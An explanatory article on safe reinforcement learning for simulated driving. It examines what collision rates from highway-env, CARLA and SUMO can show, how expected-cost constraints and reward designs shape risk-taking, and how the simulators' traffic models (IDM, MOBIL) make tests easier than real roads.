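# Driving Simulators as Evidence in Safe Reinforcement Learning

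## Safe reinforcement learning and what a simulated driving test measures

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the harm such a program does during or after learning. Driving is a common test case. A car learning by trial and error on a public road would crash, so researchers mostly train and test it in a simulator. Much of this work uses a few free programs, chiefly highway-env, CARLA and SUMO. Studies usually report a collision rate, which measures how often the simulated car crashed. The conclusions that rate can support depend on what the researchers meant by "safe", the traffic they simulated and how long each run lasted.

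### A car learns to merge

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses CARLA to simulate a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road. This version of the task is simple enough to follow number by number.

At each step, which lasts an eighth of a second, the program receives an *observation* of 29 numbers that give the position, speed and heading of its own car and four neighbours, plus a few values for lanes and target speed. It responds with an *action*, which is to speed up, hold speed, slow down or change lane. It then receives a *reward* of up to about one point, most of it for driving near the target speed with a safe gap and the rest for having completed the merge. A collision subtracts 320 points. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. An *episode* is one run, which here ends at a collision or after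 320 steps (40 seconds), so the penalty for a collision roughly equals the total reward for a flawless run.

Training searches for a policy with a high *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode. Yan and colleagues use a neural network that estimates, for each action *a* in situation *s*, the return that will follow, written *Q(s,a)*. The car usually takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one. In its simplest form, the correction after each step is

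$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* the new situation, *α* the size of the correction and *γ* a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A crash lowers the estimate for the action right before it. Over many repetitions the lower value spreads back to earlier choices, such as accelerating towards a gap that was closing.

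Kiran, Sobh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a car's actions change what it observes next. Driving suits reinforcement learning for this reason. A program that labels photographs, by contrast, does not affect the next photograph.

In the merge task, a learner with no safety mechanisms crashed in nearly every training episode, but after training it avoided collisions in 97.3% of its test episodes.

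### From a fine to a limit

The standard definition of safe reinforcement learning comes from *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which describes it as learning policies that maximise expected return where it also matters to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A method can therefore meet the definition by being safe during learning, during deployment, or both.

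A designer can penalise crashes, as in the merge task, but cannot tell from the size of the penalty how often the car will crash. Suppose that forcing its way into the current gap, instead of waiting for the next one, earns the car 60 more points if it works and loses 500 if it crashes (the penalty plus the points it would have gone on to collect). If the crash probability is *p*, the expected gain is 60(1 − *p*) − 500*p*, so a policy that maximises return will take the gap whenever *p* is below about 11%.

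OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, used a self-driving car to explain the alternative: choose an acceptable collision rate first, then let the training process raise or lower the fine until the car meets it. In the accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this approach as the field's main formalism. Its mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost *c*, kept separate from the reward,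 and a limit *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

The goal is to find the policy *π* with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected total cost is at most *d*, a limit chosen by a person. Many algorithms solve this problem with an adjustable penalty *λ*. They train the policy on *r* − *λc*, raising *λ* while the average cost exceeds *d* and lowering it when the cost falls below *d*. Expected cost remains the usual constraint in the field, and *SGPC* (2026), a paper on a new training method, still starts from it.

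### Meeting the limit and crashing anyway

The constraint's weakness is that it limits only expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash often. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, and everything else costs 0. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash per episode. With *d* = 0.01, a policy that crashes in 8 of every 1,000 episodes satisfies the constraint, but at that rate a car that made two such merges a day would crash about six times a year.

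An average also doesn't show how the cost is distributed across episodes. Suppose each second spent too close to another car costs 1, a collision costs 20, and the limit is an average of 1 per episode. One policy follows too closely for one second in every episode and never crashes. Another keeps a safe distance in 95 out of 100 episodes and crashes in the other five. Both policies average 1 per episode, so both meet the limit.

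Many formulations discount costs as they do rewards, so a later crash counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the value Yan and colleagues used for their networks, a crash at step 300 counts about 5% as much as a crash at the start. A policy that crashed at step 300 in 15% of its episodes would have an expected discounted cost of about 0.007, still under a limit of 0.01.

Specialists already know this. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state that their constraint bounds the expected accumulated cost but does not guarantee that every run stays within that bound. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) sort safety requirements into those a system satisfies at every step, those it satisfies with a set probability and those its design merely encourages. They place the expected-cost limit in the last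 and weakest group. A reader who sees "satisfies the safety constraint" in an abstract should therefore check what the constraint requires.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Studies use the word for at least three different achievements.

Safety can mean *few violations after training*. To measure this, researchers freeze the policy, run it for some number of test episodes and count the violations. Many algorithms for constrained problems aim only at this kind of safety. Vignola and colleagues note that these algorithms ensure safety once learning has converged, but may break the limits before then.

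The criterion *few violations during training* covers every violation the car committed while it learned. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting this separately, as the average cost over all of training, alongside the final policy's reward and costs. It matters most when the learning happens on a physical machine. Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, so if a policy learns only in simulation, a clean training record matters mainly for what it suggests about a later stage, such as fine-tuning on a real vehicle.

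The two counts can come apart, as the merge results show.

| Method and traffic | Training episodes without a collision | Test episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learner, ordinary traffic | 0% | 97.3% |
| Learner with an adjustable fine, ordinary traffic | 84.6% | 57.1% |
| Yan and colleagues' method, ordinary traffic | 100% | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues' method, neighbours sometimes force a lane change | 100% | 95.4% |

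By the training count, the learner with the adjustable fine is far safer than the plain one; by the test count it is far more dangerous. (It was a comparison method in a paper proposing something else, so its poor showing may owe something to tuning.)

A claim of *no violation under stated assumptions* is mathematical, and it usually relies on a component, often called a shield, that checks each action before the car carries it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual logic. The shield computes every state that could follow from an action and approves the action only if each of those states is safe and leaves another safe action available. If the car starts in a safe state, it stays in safe states until the episode ends. The argument needs a model that covers everything the real car and its surroundings might do. The paper adds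 that, in practice, researchers often weaken the requirement to "legal safety". This leaves out unavoidable violations that other road users cause, so a legally safe car can still be hit.

Hard limits of this kind suit collisions better than averages do, because a single violation is already a catastrophe. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) makes this argument and notes that such limits require an accurate model. The last row of the table may show what happens when the model doesn't cover an event. Yan and colleagues' method checks actions against a safe-distance rule, derived for a car following another that may brake as hard as it can. The rule was not derived for a neighbouring car that swerves into the lane, which may well be why 4.6% of those test episodes ended in a collision.

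### The parts of a simulated test

The *ego vehicle* is the car that the policy controls. *Background traffic* is all the other simulated road users, which in most studies move according to a fairly simple formula. A *scenario* specifies the road layout, the starting arrangement and the ego vehicle's task.

A scenario's name does not reliably indicate what it tests. In the *Ego Merge At Highway evaluation scenario*, documented by the testing-software vendor Foretellix, the ego vehicle drives up the entry road and joins the highway. In highway-env's standard merge task, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Merge* page, the ego vehicle is already on the highway and has to make room for cars coming off the ramp. A policy could do well at one without ever having attempted the other. Speeds also vary widely. The Farama task rewards speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, whereas Yan and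 colleagues cap the ego vehicle at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and start the surrounding cars at 5 to 6 metres per second.

The *horizon* is the maximum duration of an episode, and the meaning of a collision rate depends on it. If each episode lasts 40 seconds, one crash per 100 episodes is nearly one crash per hour of driving. At 36 km/h or less, the car covers at most 400 metres in an episode, so the same figure is at least one crash every 40 kilometres. If a paper gives only the percentage of episodes that end in a crash, readers have to work out the rates per hour and per kilometre themselves.

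The last element is the *score*. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA and lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and an overall driving score as the most common measures. No single measure is enough. For example, a car can keep its collision rate low by never leaving the slip road. The plain learner avoided collisions in 97.3% of merge tests but completed the merge in only 59.3% of them.

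The result of a simulated test also depends on how the background traffic responds. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's actions change what happens next. For example, the ego vehicle pulls out, the car behind brakes, and the policy must deal with the result. In *log replay*, the background cars repeat movements recorded on a real road, whatever the ego vehicle does. This can make a policy look less safe or safer than it is. If the ego vehicle pulls out ahead of a recorded car that would have slowed in reality, the recorded car hits it, and the test counts a crash that a human driver might have prevented. If the recorded driver had slowed for some other car, the ego vehicle gets a gap that it did nothing to create. Simulated drivers that react avoid both problems, but someone has to invent their reactions.

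### What one collision rate may have to support

The same figure can stand behind three claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim from a simulated driving test is that one method crashes less than another in that simulator. *Z-Merge* (2025), a study of automated cars that coordinate their merging, reports a collision rate up to 57% lower than one rival method's. This is a real improvement, and simulators are good for measuring it because both methods can face the same roads and traffic. But a method can beat a rival and still crash often. The new method's collision rate was 2.66% when 60% of the vehicles were automated, while another method in the same comparison, which only adjusted the gaps between cars and never changed lanes, stayed at or below 0.11% throughout.

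A stronger claim is that the policy is safe in this simulator, which covers any situation the simulator can produce. Yan and colleagues found no collisions in ten runs of 100 episodes in ordinary merging traffic, but collisions appeared when they let neighbouring cars force their way across. How well such results support the claim depends on the number of episodes and on who chose the scenarios.

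The strongest claim is that the policy would be safe on a road. To support that claim, the simulated traffic, vehicle and sensing would have to resemble the real ones in every way that affects crashes. In the merge study, the policy received other cars' positions directly from the simulator rather than from a camera or radar, so it never had to cope with a misjudged distance. Yan and colleagues do not claim road safety, and they list perception and progress towards real-world experiments as future work. Showing that the policy is safe in the simulator requires evidence beyond the comparison, and showing that it is safe on the road requires further evidence. The following sections examine these two steps.

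## How highway-env, CARLA and SUMO became standard tests

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center began writing SUMO in 2001 to study how traffic moves through cities. A group that wanted to train cars to drive using cameras released CARLA in 2017. Edouard Leurent released highway-env in 2018 for research on driving decisions, such as when to change lanes or slow down. Researchers later used all three to test whether a learned policy crashes, which requires something different from each simulator.

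### A tool for traffic planners

SUMO simulates each vehicle separately, while coarser models treat traffic as a flow. In *SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility)*, Krajzewicz, Hertkorn and colleagues (2002) wrote that traffic has to be simulated because it is too complex and chaotic to model exactly.

SUMO's Eclipse Foundation page, *Simulation of Urban MObility*, explains why the developers gave the program away. Many free traffic simulators already existed, but students had written them for a thesis and nobody supported them afterwards. Results from different simulators were also almost impossible to compare. The developers therefore intended SUMO to be a common tool from its first public release in 2002, well before deep reinforcement learning.

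SUMO's developers wanted to simulate whole cities faster than real time. That goal suits planners who need to know where queues will form and can tolerate unrealistic near misses between individual cars. Reinforcement learning came to SUMO indirectly, through TraCI, an interface that lets an outside program control vehicles while the simulation runs. A learning algorithm can use TraCI to control one car while SUMO controls the rest.

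### An open city and a weak first driver

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built CARLA for the many research groups that could not afford a robotic car. Free racing simulators had no pedestrians, junctions or traffic rules. Commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V looked realistic but gave researchers little control and no detailed record of traffic violations. CARLA runs on a commercial game engine, and the team employed digital artists to create buildings, vehicles and pedestrians that anyone could reuse. The first version had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing.

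The same paper compared three ways of driving. A classic pipeline used separate components to see, plan and steer. An imitation learner copied about 14 hours of human driving. A reinforcement learner practised for 10 million steps, or roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. It earned reward for speed and progress and lost it for colliding or straying onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. All three were allowed to ignore speed limits and red lights. An episode counted as a success if the car reached its destination within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h.

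The table gives the percentage of successful episodes in the training town and weather. Its last column comes from a rerun that CARLA's developers published the following April.

| Task | Classic pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, 2018 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, empty road | 98 | 95 | 89 | 88 |
| One turn, empty road | 82 | 89 | 34 | 24 |
| Full route, empty road | 80 | 86 | 14 | 11 |
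| Full route with traffic | 77 | 83 | 7 | 7 |

In the unfamiliar town, the reinforcement learning agent completed 2% of the routes with traffic. Dosovitskiy and colleagues offered several explanations. Reinforcement learning usually needs extensive tuning, which was impractical in a slow, realistic simulator. For the same reason, they trained the agent for only 10 million steps, although hundreds of millions are common. City driving may also be harder than the games and mazes on which the algorithm had done well.

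These success rates do not measure safety, because test episodes continued after a collision and a car could hit something and still succeed. The researchers logged crashes separately. The reinforcement learner hit another car every 0.58 km but a pedestrian only every 17.8 km, while the imitation learner hit a pedestrian every 6.35 km. The researchers suggested that the large penalty for hitting pedestrians might explain the reinforcement learner's lower rate of pedestrian collisions.

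The rerun appeared with CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018), which packaged the tasks and the trained driving agents for others to use. To test a new agent, users only had to write one function that turned observations into control signals. The developers invited readers to beat their agents and said they wanted CARLA to become "the standard tool for evaluation of autonomous driving algorithms".

CARLA's developers described the new results as very close to the old ones, which is true of the reinforcement learner's success on the hardest task. Its crash figures changed much more. The same driver now hit a car every 0.24 km, down from 0.58 km, and a pedestrian every 5.4 km. The developers attributed the discrepancies to randomness and to small changes in how surfaces looked. But the car figure varied by only about 0.01 km across three repeat runs, so randomness of that kind can hardly explain the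 drop. Either the new version of the simulator more than doubled the crash rate of an unchanged driver, or the developers had changed how they counted crashes. A reader comparing collision rates from two CARLA papers should check the version number first.

A 7% success rate was also easy to beat. In *CIRL*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018) combined imitation with reinforcement learning and reported higher success rates from camera images alone. CIRL then became a reference point itself, used for comparison in one of the CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed.

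### Ten small driving tasks

highway-env is much smaller than the other two. It draws cars as simple shapes seen from above and normally gives the policy their positions and speeds, so nothing has to be recognised in a camera image. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after free reinforcement learning software, now maintains it. The documentation, HighwayEnv's *Environments*, lists ten tasks, including a motorway, a merge, a roundabout, a junction without traffic lights and a car park. Seven of the ten ask the policy to choose from a short list of actions, and the other three ask for continuous control.

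Several other free programs overlap with highway-env, CARLA and SUMO. Flow (2017) connects SUMO to reinforcement learning software. SMARTS (2020) focuses on traffic in which many cars learn at once, and MetaDrive (2021) can generate new road layouts or import recorded traffic. *CommonRoad-RL*, by Wang, Krasowski and Althoff, describes software that turns a library of more than 4,000 traffic scenarios into reinforcement learning tasks. Some scenarios come from recordings of real roads, others from SUMO.

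### Why researchers adopted them

Convenience is a large part of why these simulators became standard tests, and much of it comes from Gym, an interface that OpenAI released in 2016 and Farama continues as Gymnasium. Gym reduces any task to two commands. One starts an episode and returns the first observation. The other takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode is over. An algorithm written for Gym needs no information about cars, so a researcher can switch it from a video game to a driving task by changing a line or two. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) did roughly this in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, which presents a general method for stopping a policy from flickering between actions. They tested it on Atari games and on driving tasks in a simulator they call Highway.

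Wang and colleagues point out that full driving simulators such as CARLA need extra code before a learning algorithm can use them, while ready-made environments connect directly but often have only simple traffic.

Speed also favours simple simulators. Aradi (2020), in *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated that a basic dynamic model of a car takes 10 to 50 times as long to compute as a purely geometric one, and a detailed model with realistic tyres takes 100 to 300 times as long. Over millions of steps, this difference determines whether a project is feasible, and Aradi gave it as the main reason the field prefers simple models. The survey found no reinforcement learning work that used CarSim or CarMaker, the professional tools for vehicle dynamics. They are expensive and slow, and they lacked an interface to Python, the language most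 of this research uses.

Free code also matters, provided somebody maintains it. In *Choose Your Simulator Wisely*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) checked which simulators still had active developers. SUMO was the only free traffic-flow simulator that did, since development of Flow and CityFlow had lapsed. Among free simulators covering everything from sensors to control, CARLA was the only one they could confirm was maintained. Development had stopped on two well-known alternatives, Microsoft's AirSim and LG's SVL. SUMO and CARLA succeeded partly because they were still maintained after development of their competitors had stopped. highway-env did not have this advantage, since it was one of eleven maintained simulators in its category.

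CARLA supplied ready-made baselines early, which saved researchers the work of rebuilding other people's methods. Reviewers who ask for comparisons with earlier papers may also have encouraged researchers to reuse the same simulators, because a comparison is easiest in the simulator the earlier paper used. The size of this effect is hard to establish because journals rarely publish their reviews.

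None of these reasons is about whether a simulated crash resembles a real one. A simulator's popularity is evidence that it is cheap, convenient and well supported, but its only benefit for a safety claim is that results are easier to compare.

### Do three programs really dominate?

Nobody seems to have counted how often each simulator is used across the whole literature on learned driving, or across the part concerned with safety. The available evidence better supports calling highway-env, CARLA and SUMO widely used than calling them dominant.

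In a January 2020 survey, Aradi called SUMO the most popular choice for modelling traffic, without giving a count. TORCS, a racing simulator, was the favourite for vehicle dynamics. The survey listed CARLA as one of several options for detailed sensors. Its overview of simulators left out highway-env, which is now treated as standard alongside SUMO and CARLA.

Li and colleagues report that more than half of the autonomous driving methods published in 2022 and 2023, and more than 70% of those for driving decisions, used simulation for training or testing. These figures cover all simulators together, and researchers had many to choose from. The review lists 46, counting only those with at least 100 citations or 100 stars on a code-sharing site.

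Two undated presentations give download figures for SUMO. DLR's *Simulation of Urban Mobility* gives roughly 30,000 downloads a year at the time of version 0.30.0. Hilbrich's *Eclipse SUMO* gives more than 45,000 for the previous year, along with about 15,000 Google Scholar results for "sumo traffic". Most of the people who downloaded SUMO may well be traffic engineers with no interest in reinforcement learning. We also cannot use these figures to rank the three simulators without matching figures for CARLA and highway-env.

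### About 100 papers, many different tests

The most detailed count is the CARLA review by Delavari and colleagues, which covers only studies with a single learning car. They describe the papers as coming from IEEE and ACM, two large engineering and computing publishers, though a few came from elsewhere. Because the review includes only CARLA papers, it cannot show what share of the field uses CARLA. Its focus on two publishers also leaves out much of the work at machine learning conferences, where many new safe reinforcement learning algorithms first appear.

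Within those limits the review is informative. Its table of methods lists 99 papers:

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning and close variants | 22 |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 16 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 13 |
| Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) | 12 |
| Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) | 6 |
| Methods that learn or use a model of the surroundings | 4 |
| Hybrids of the two approaches | 3 |
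| Everything else, including comparative studies | 23 |

More than 80% of the papers use general-purpose *model-free* algorithms, which learn what to do without learning to predict what the traffic will do next. Delavari and colleagues note that most of the work on learning to drive in CARLA has no explicit safety mechanism, so only a small share of it is about learning to drive safely.

The review's tables of rewards and scores list 72 papers that penalise collisions during training but only 35 that report a collision rate afterwards. Average reward is the most common score, used in 54 papers, followed by success rate, used in 44. The number of papers that measure crashes is probably higher than 35, because some count collisions within a broader infraction score and the tables list only representative studies. Still, researchers can train a car to avoid crashes and then report a score that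 combines crashes with speed and smooth steering.

Comparison is also difficult because studies use many different evaluation metrics, of which Delavari and colleagues counted 95. They also found that researchers created most scenarios themselves, although some papers use shared benchmarks such as the 2017 tasks, NoCrash or the CARLA Leaderboard. The review's task groups include general urban driving, junctions, roundabouts, motorways, parking and racing. CARLA has ten official towns, but most studies use only a few, particularly Town01 and Town02, the two towns in the 2017 paper, which together had 4.3 km of road. Roundabouts and multi-lane motorways, found in later towns, appear less often.

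Two studies can therefore use the same simulator and still run different tests. Wang and colleagues made the same complaint about the field in general. They said that researchers usually build an environment to suit their own question, and that few compare these environments because rebuilding them takes so much effort. To show how much design choices matter, they trained cars with one algorithm on 3,000 motorway scenarios from real recordings, each 40 seconds long, and changed one choice at a time. Cars rewarded only for final outcomes, such as arriving or crashing, crashed significantly less than cars that also received step-by-step guidance, perhaps because nobody had tuned the guidance. Cars modelled as a moving point did moderately better than cars modelled with a steering geometry. A point can move sideways to avoid a collision, and Wang and colleagues warn that a real car might be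 unable to follow some of those paths.

### Recorded traffic and robots without roads

Newer driving testbeds increasingly start from recorded trajectories. Li and colleagues list six maintained driving-policy simulators released from 2021 onwards, including nuPlan and Waymax, and all but one, a racing simulator, can import such recordings. highway-env cannot import them either. This shows what developers have prioritized, but not how many papers have used these simulators.

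Much research on safe reinforcement learning does not involve driving. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) credits OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) and its successor Safety-Gymnasium (2023) with establishing the common tasks on which researchers compare safe algorithms. In a typical task, a simulated robot heads for a goal on a flat floor and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. The paper's table of popular benchmarks marks eight as concerned with safety, including grid worlds, a shooting game and industrial planning problems. None of the eight is a driving simulator, although the paper mentions CARLA elsewhere as an example of learning from images. When a driving paper uses an algorithm with a good safety record, that record may therefore come from tests on these simulated robots.

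CRAX is a new suite of this kind, and its main contribution is speed. Older suites simulate physics on the CPU, so the GPU that trains the network has to wait for data. CRAX runs both on the GPU and trains up to 200 times faster than comparable suites. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It counts collisions, excessive speed, leaving a permitted area, rising above a set height and touching the ground with the wrong limb as safety violations.

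The extra speed makes the evidence better by allowing more training and testing. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Dosovitskiy and colleagues could run in CARLA. They normally repeated the training ten times from different random starts and tested each final policy over 128 episodes. None of the seven safe learning methods they compared was best on every task, and learning safe behavior from images remained largely unsolved. If the ranking of algorithms changes from one robot task to another, a ranking based on robot tasks is weak evidence of how the algorithms would rank at driving.

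CRAX again defines "safe" as an average cost under a limit, here 25 per episode. In a task that adds one unit of cost for each step in contact with a solid obstacle, a robot could spend 24 steps of every episode touching one and still count as safe.

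## What the simulators assume about other traffic and collisions

Whether a simulated manoeuvre ends in a crash depends partly on the rules the simulator's developers wrote for how other cars respond to the ego vehicle and what counts as a collision. For highway-env, CARLA and SUMO, these rules are public in the documentation and source code, and a researcher can change most of them with a line or two of code.

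### Forty seconds on a simulated motorway

The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page lists the defaults for highway-v0, the basic motorway task in highway-env: four lanes, 50 other vehicles and 40-second episodes. Once a second, the policy chooses to speed up, slow down, move left, move right or carry on, and built-in controllers then steer and accelerate. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* gives these controllers only three target speeds, 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, so the policy cannot brake below 20 (72 km/h). If the car ahead slows to 15 metres per second, the policy must change lane or eventually hit that car.

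Each second brings a reward between 0 and 1. The Farama Foundation's code for the task adds up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right, subtracts 1 for a crash and rescales the total:

$$R = \frac{1 + 0.4\,x + 0.1\,\ell - C}{1.5}$$

Here *x* rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, *ℓ* rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost, and *C* is 1 if the ego vehicle has crashed and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0 while the ego vehicle is off the road, but the episode continues.

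The crash penalty is small, equal to the extra reward for driving at 30 instead of 20 metres per second for two and a half seconds. A crash also ends the episode, so the ego vehicle loses all further reward. Even so, a policy that maximises total reward under the default settings will take large risks. Suppose the vehicle is in the right-hand lane at 20 metres per second, earning 0.73 a second, and one risky overtaking move would let it drive at 30 and earn 1 a second until the end of the episode. The policy will make the move if the chance of a crash is below about 27%. This threshold is almost the same with 20 seconds left as with 40.

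Total reward can also hide a crash. A car that drives in the right-hand lane at 30 metres per second and crashes in the 30th second collects about as much reward as one that drives there at 20 metres per second for the full 40 seconds without crashing. If a paper reported only average reward, readers could not tell these two drivers apart.

The developers deliberately kept the reward simple. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* explains that they forbid negative rewards because a policy that expected only losses might crash to end the episode early. They also chose not to reward a safe following distance, expecting policies to learn one anyway because the car ahead "could brake at any time". In highway-v0, however, a background car has little reason to brake unless something slower is in front of it, so policies seldom encounter the braking that would teach them to keep their distance.

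The starting positions make the task easier still. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* places each new car beyond the furthest one already on the road. The task creates the ego vehicle first, so all 50 other cars start ahead of it, spread over roughly a kilometre. They start at 70–80% of the speed limit, or 21 to 24 metres per second, and try to keep that speed. At 25 metres per second, the ego vehicle gains about 100 metres on the traffic during an episode, enough to pass about five cars. At 30 it passes about fourteen, and at 20 most of the traffic pulls away from it. A policy can therefore get a low collision rate in highway-v0 by driving slowly and encountering almost no other cars, and only its average speed would reveal this.

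### The Intelligent Driver Model

The background cars choose their acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Martin Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page gives the formula, here with the gap written as *s*:

$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The values below come from the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* and the starting speeds above.

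| Symbol | Meaning | Value in highway-v0 |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | The car's speed | Varies |
| *v*₀ | The speed it tries to keep | 21 to 24 m/s |
| *s* | Distance to the car ahead, centre to centre | Varies |
| *s*\* | Desired gap, on the same measure | From the second formula |
| Δ*v* | The car's speed minus that of the car ahead | Varies |
| *a* | Acceleration from rest on a clear road | 3 m/s² |
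| *b* | Comfortable braking | 5 m/s² |
| *s*₀ | Desired gap at a standstill | 10 m, of which 5 m is car length |
| *T* | Desired time gap | 1.5 s |
| *δ* | How sharply acceleration fades near *v*₀ | Random, 3.5 to 4.5 |

On a clear road, the last term in the first formula is zero and the car settles at *v*₀. Behind another car, the desired gap grows with the car's own speed and with how fast it is approaching the car ahead. When the real gap is smaller than the desired gap, the formula always gives a braking value, which grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the real one.

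The formula includes no reaction time or perception errors, so a car always responds to the exact current distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. In the main loop of the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract*, every background car recalculates its acceleration 15 times a second, while the policy makes one decision a second.

### A bad cut-in that causes no crash

Suppose the ego vehicle, at 20 metres per second, moves into a lane 5 metres ahead of an IDM car doing 24. The distance between their centres is 10 metres. The follower's desired gap is

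$$s^* = 10 + 24 \times 1.5 + \frac{24 \times 4}{2\sqrt{3 \times 5}} \approx 58.4 \text{ m}$$

The follower is already at its desired speed, so the first two terms of the formula cancel, and it demands an acceleration of

$$\dot v = -3 \times \left(\frac{58.4}{10}\right)^2 \approx -102 \text{ m/s}^2$$

That is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond what any car's brakes can do. The Farama Foundation's code caps the result at 6 m/s² in either direction, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. At 6 m/s², the follower matches the ego vehicle's speed in two thirds of a second and closes the gap by less than 1.5 metres, leaving more than 3 metres. The episode continues, and the reward includes no penalty for forcing another driver to brake as hard as it could.

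A human driver needs time to notice the car and move a foot to the brake. If the follower kept its speed for one second before braking just as hard, the gap would shrink by 4 metres during the delay and another 1.3 metres during braking, and the follower would hit the ego vehicle. In this cut-in, any delay longer than about 0.9 seconds causes a crash. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps and speeds, with the ego vehicle always at 20 metres per second.

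| Follower's speed | Gap between bumpers | Braking demanded | Instant braking at 6 m/s² | Same braking after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m/s | 10 m | 45 m/s² | No crash | No crash |
| 24 m/s | 5 m | 102 m/s² | No crash | Crash |
| 30 m/s | 10 m | 117 m/s² | No crash | Crash |
| 30 m/s | 5 m | 264 m/s² | Crash | Crash |

In the rows where the follower travels at 30 metres per second, traffic is faster than the highway-v0 default. Without the cap, the follower in the last row would stop closing on the ego vehicle almost immediately, and the ego vehicle would avoid that crash too.

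The follower also gets more time to brake because of how the program decides which car is ahead. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.road*, a vehicle counts as in a lane once its centre is within one metre of the lane's edge. The simulated cars are two metres wide, so the follower starts braking at about the moment the ego vehicle's side reaches the line. A human driver may well take longer to decide that a drifting car is changing lanes.

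A collision-free episode in highway-v0 can mean that the policy drove well, or that the cars behind it braked to make up for its mistakes. Recording the hardest braking the ego vehicle forced on other cars would distinguish the two cases.

### Neighbours that leave 60 metres

Background cars choose their lanes with a rule called MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by a Lane change". It applies two tests. The first protects the car that would end up behind: if the move would make that car brake harder than a set limit, MOBIL rejects it. The second asks whether the move is worth making:

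$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] \ge \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

Here *a* is a car's acceleration before the move and *ã* is its acceleration afterwards. The subscript *c* stands for the car that might move, *n* for its new follower and *o* for its old one. The politeness factor *p* sets how much the followers' gains and losses count.

In highway-env's code, *p* is 0, so a car considers only its own gain, which must be at least 0.2 m/s². The safety test is strict, however, and rules out any lane change that would make the car behind brake harder than 2 m/s². When the car behind is the ego vehicle, the program calculates how hard it would brake if it were an IDM car. With the default parameters, a neighbour travelling at 22.5 m/s will move in front of an ego vehicle holding 25 m/s only if the two cars are at least 63 metres apart.

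The simulator doesn't apply this test to the ego vehicle. The policy can make a move that would require the car behind to brake at 102 m/s², about fifty times the limit for its neighbours' moves, but the neighbours will never do the same to it. Forced lane changes by neighbouring cars led to the crashes of Yan and colleagues' policy in CARLA, but they hardly ever occur in highway-v0. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes IDM traffic in general as predictable, cooperative and uniform. A later section covers the paper's tests with other kinds of driver.

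### Tasks with the same name and different traffic

Results from highway-env also depend on which variant of a task the researchers used. The highway-fast-v0 variant runs about 15 times faster than highway-v0 and has three lanes, 20 other vehicles and 30-second episodes. It gets part of its speed by simulating only five steps a second and by not checking whether the other vehicles have hit each other.

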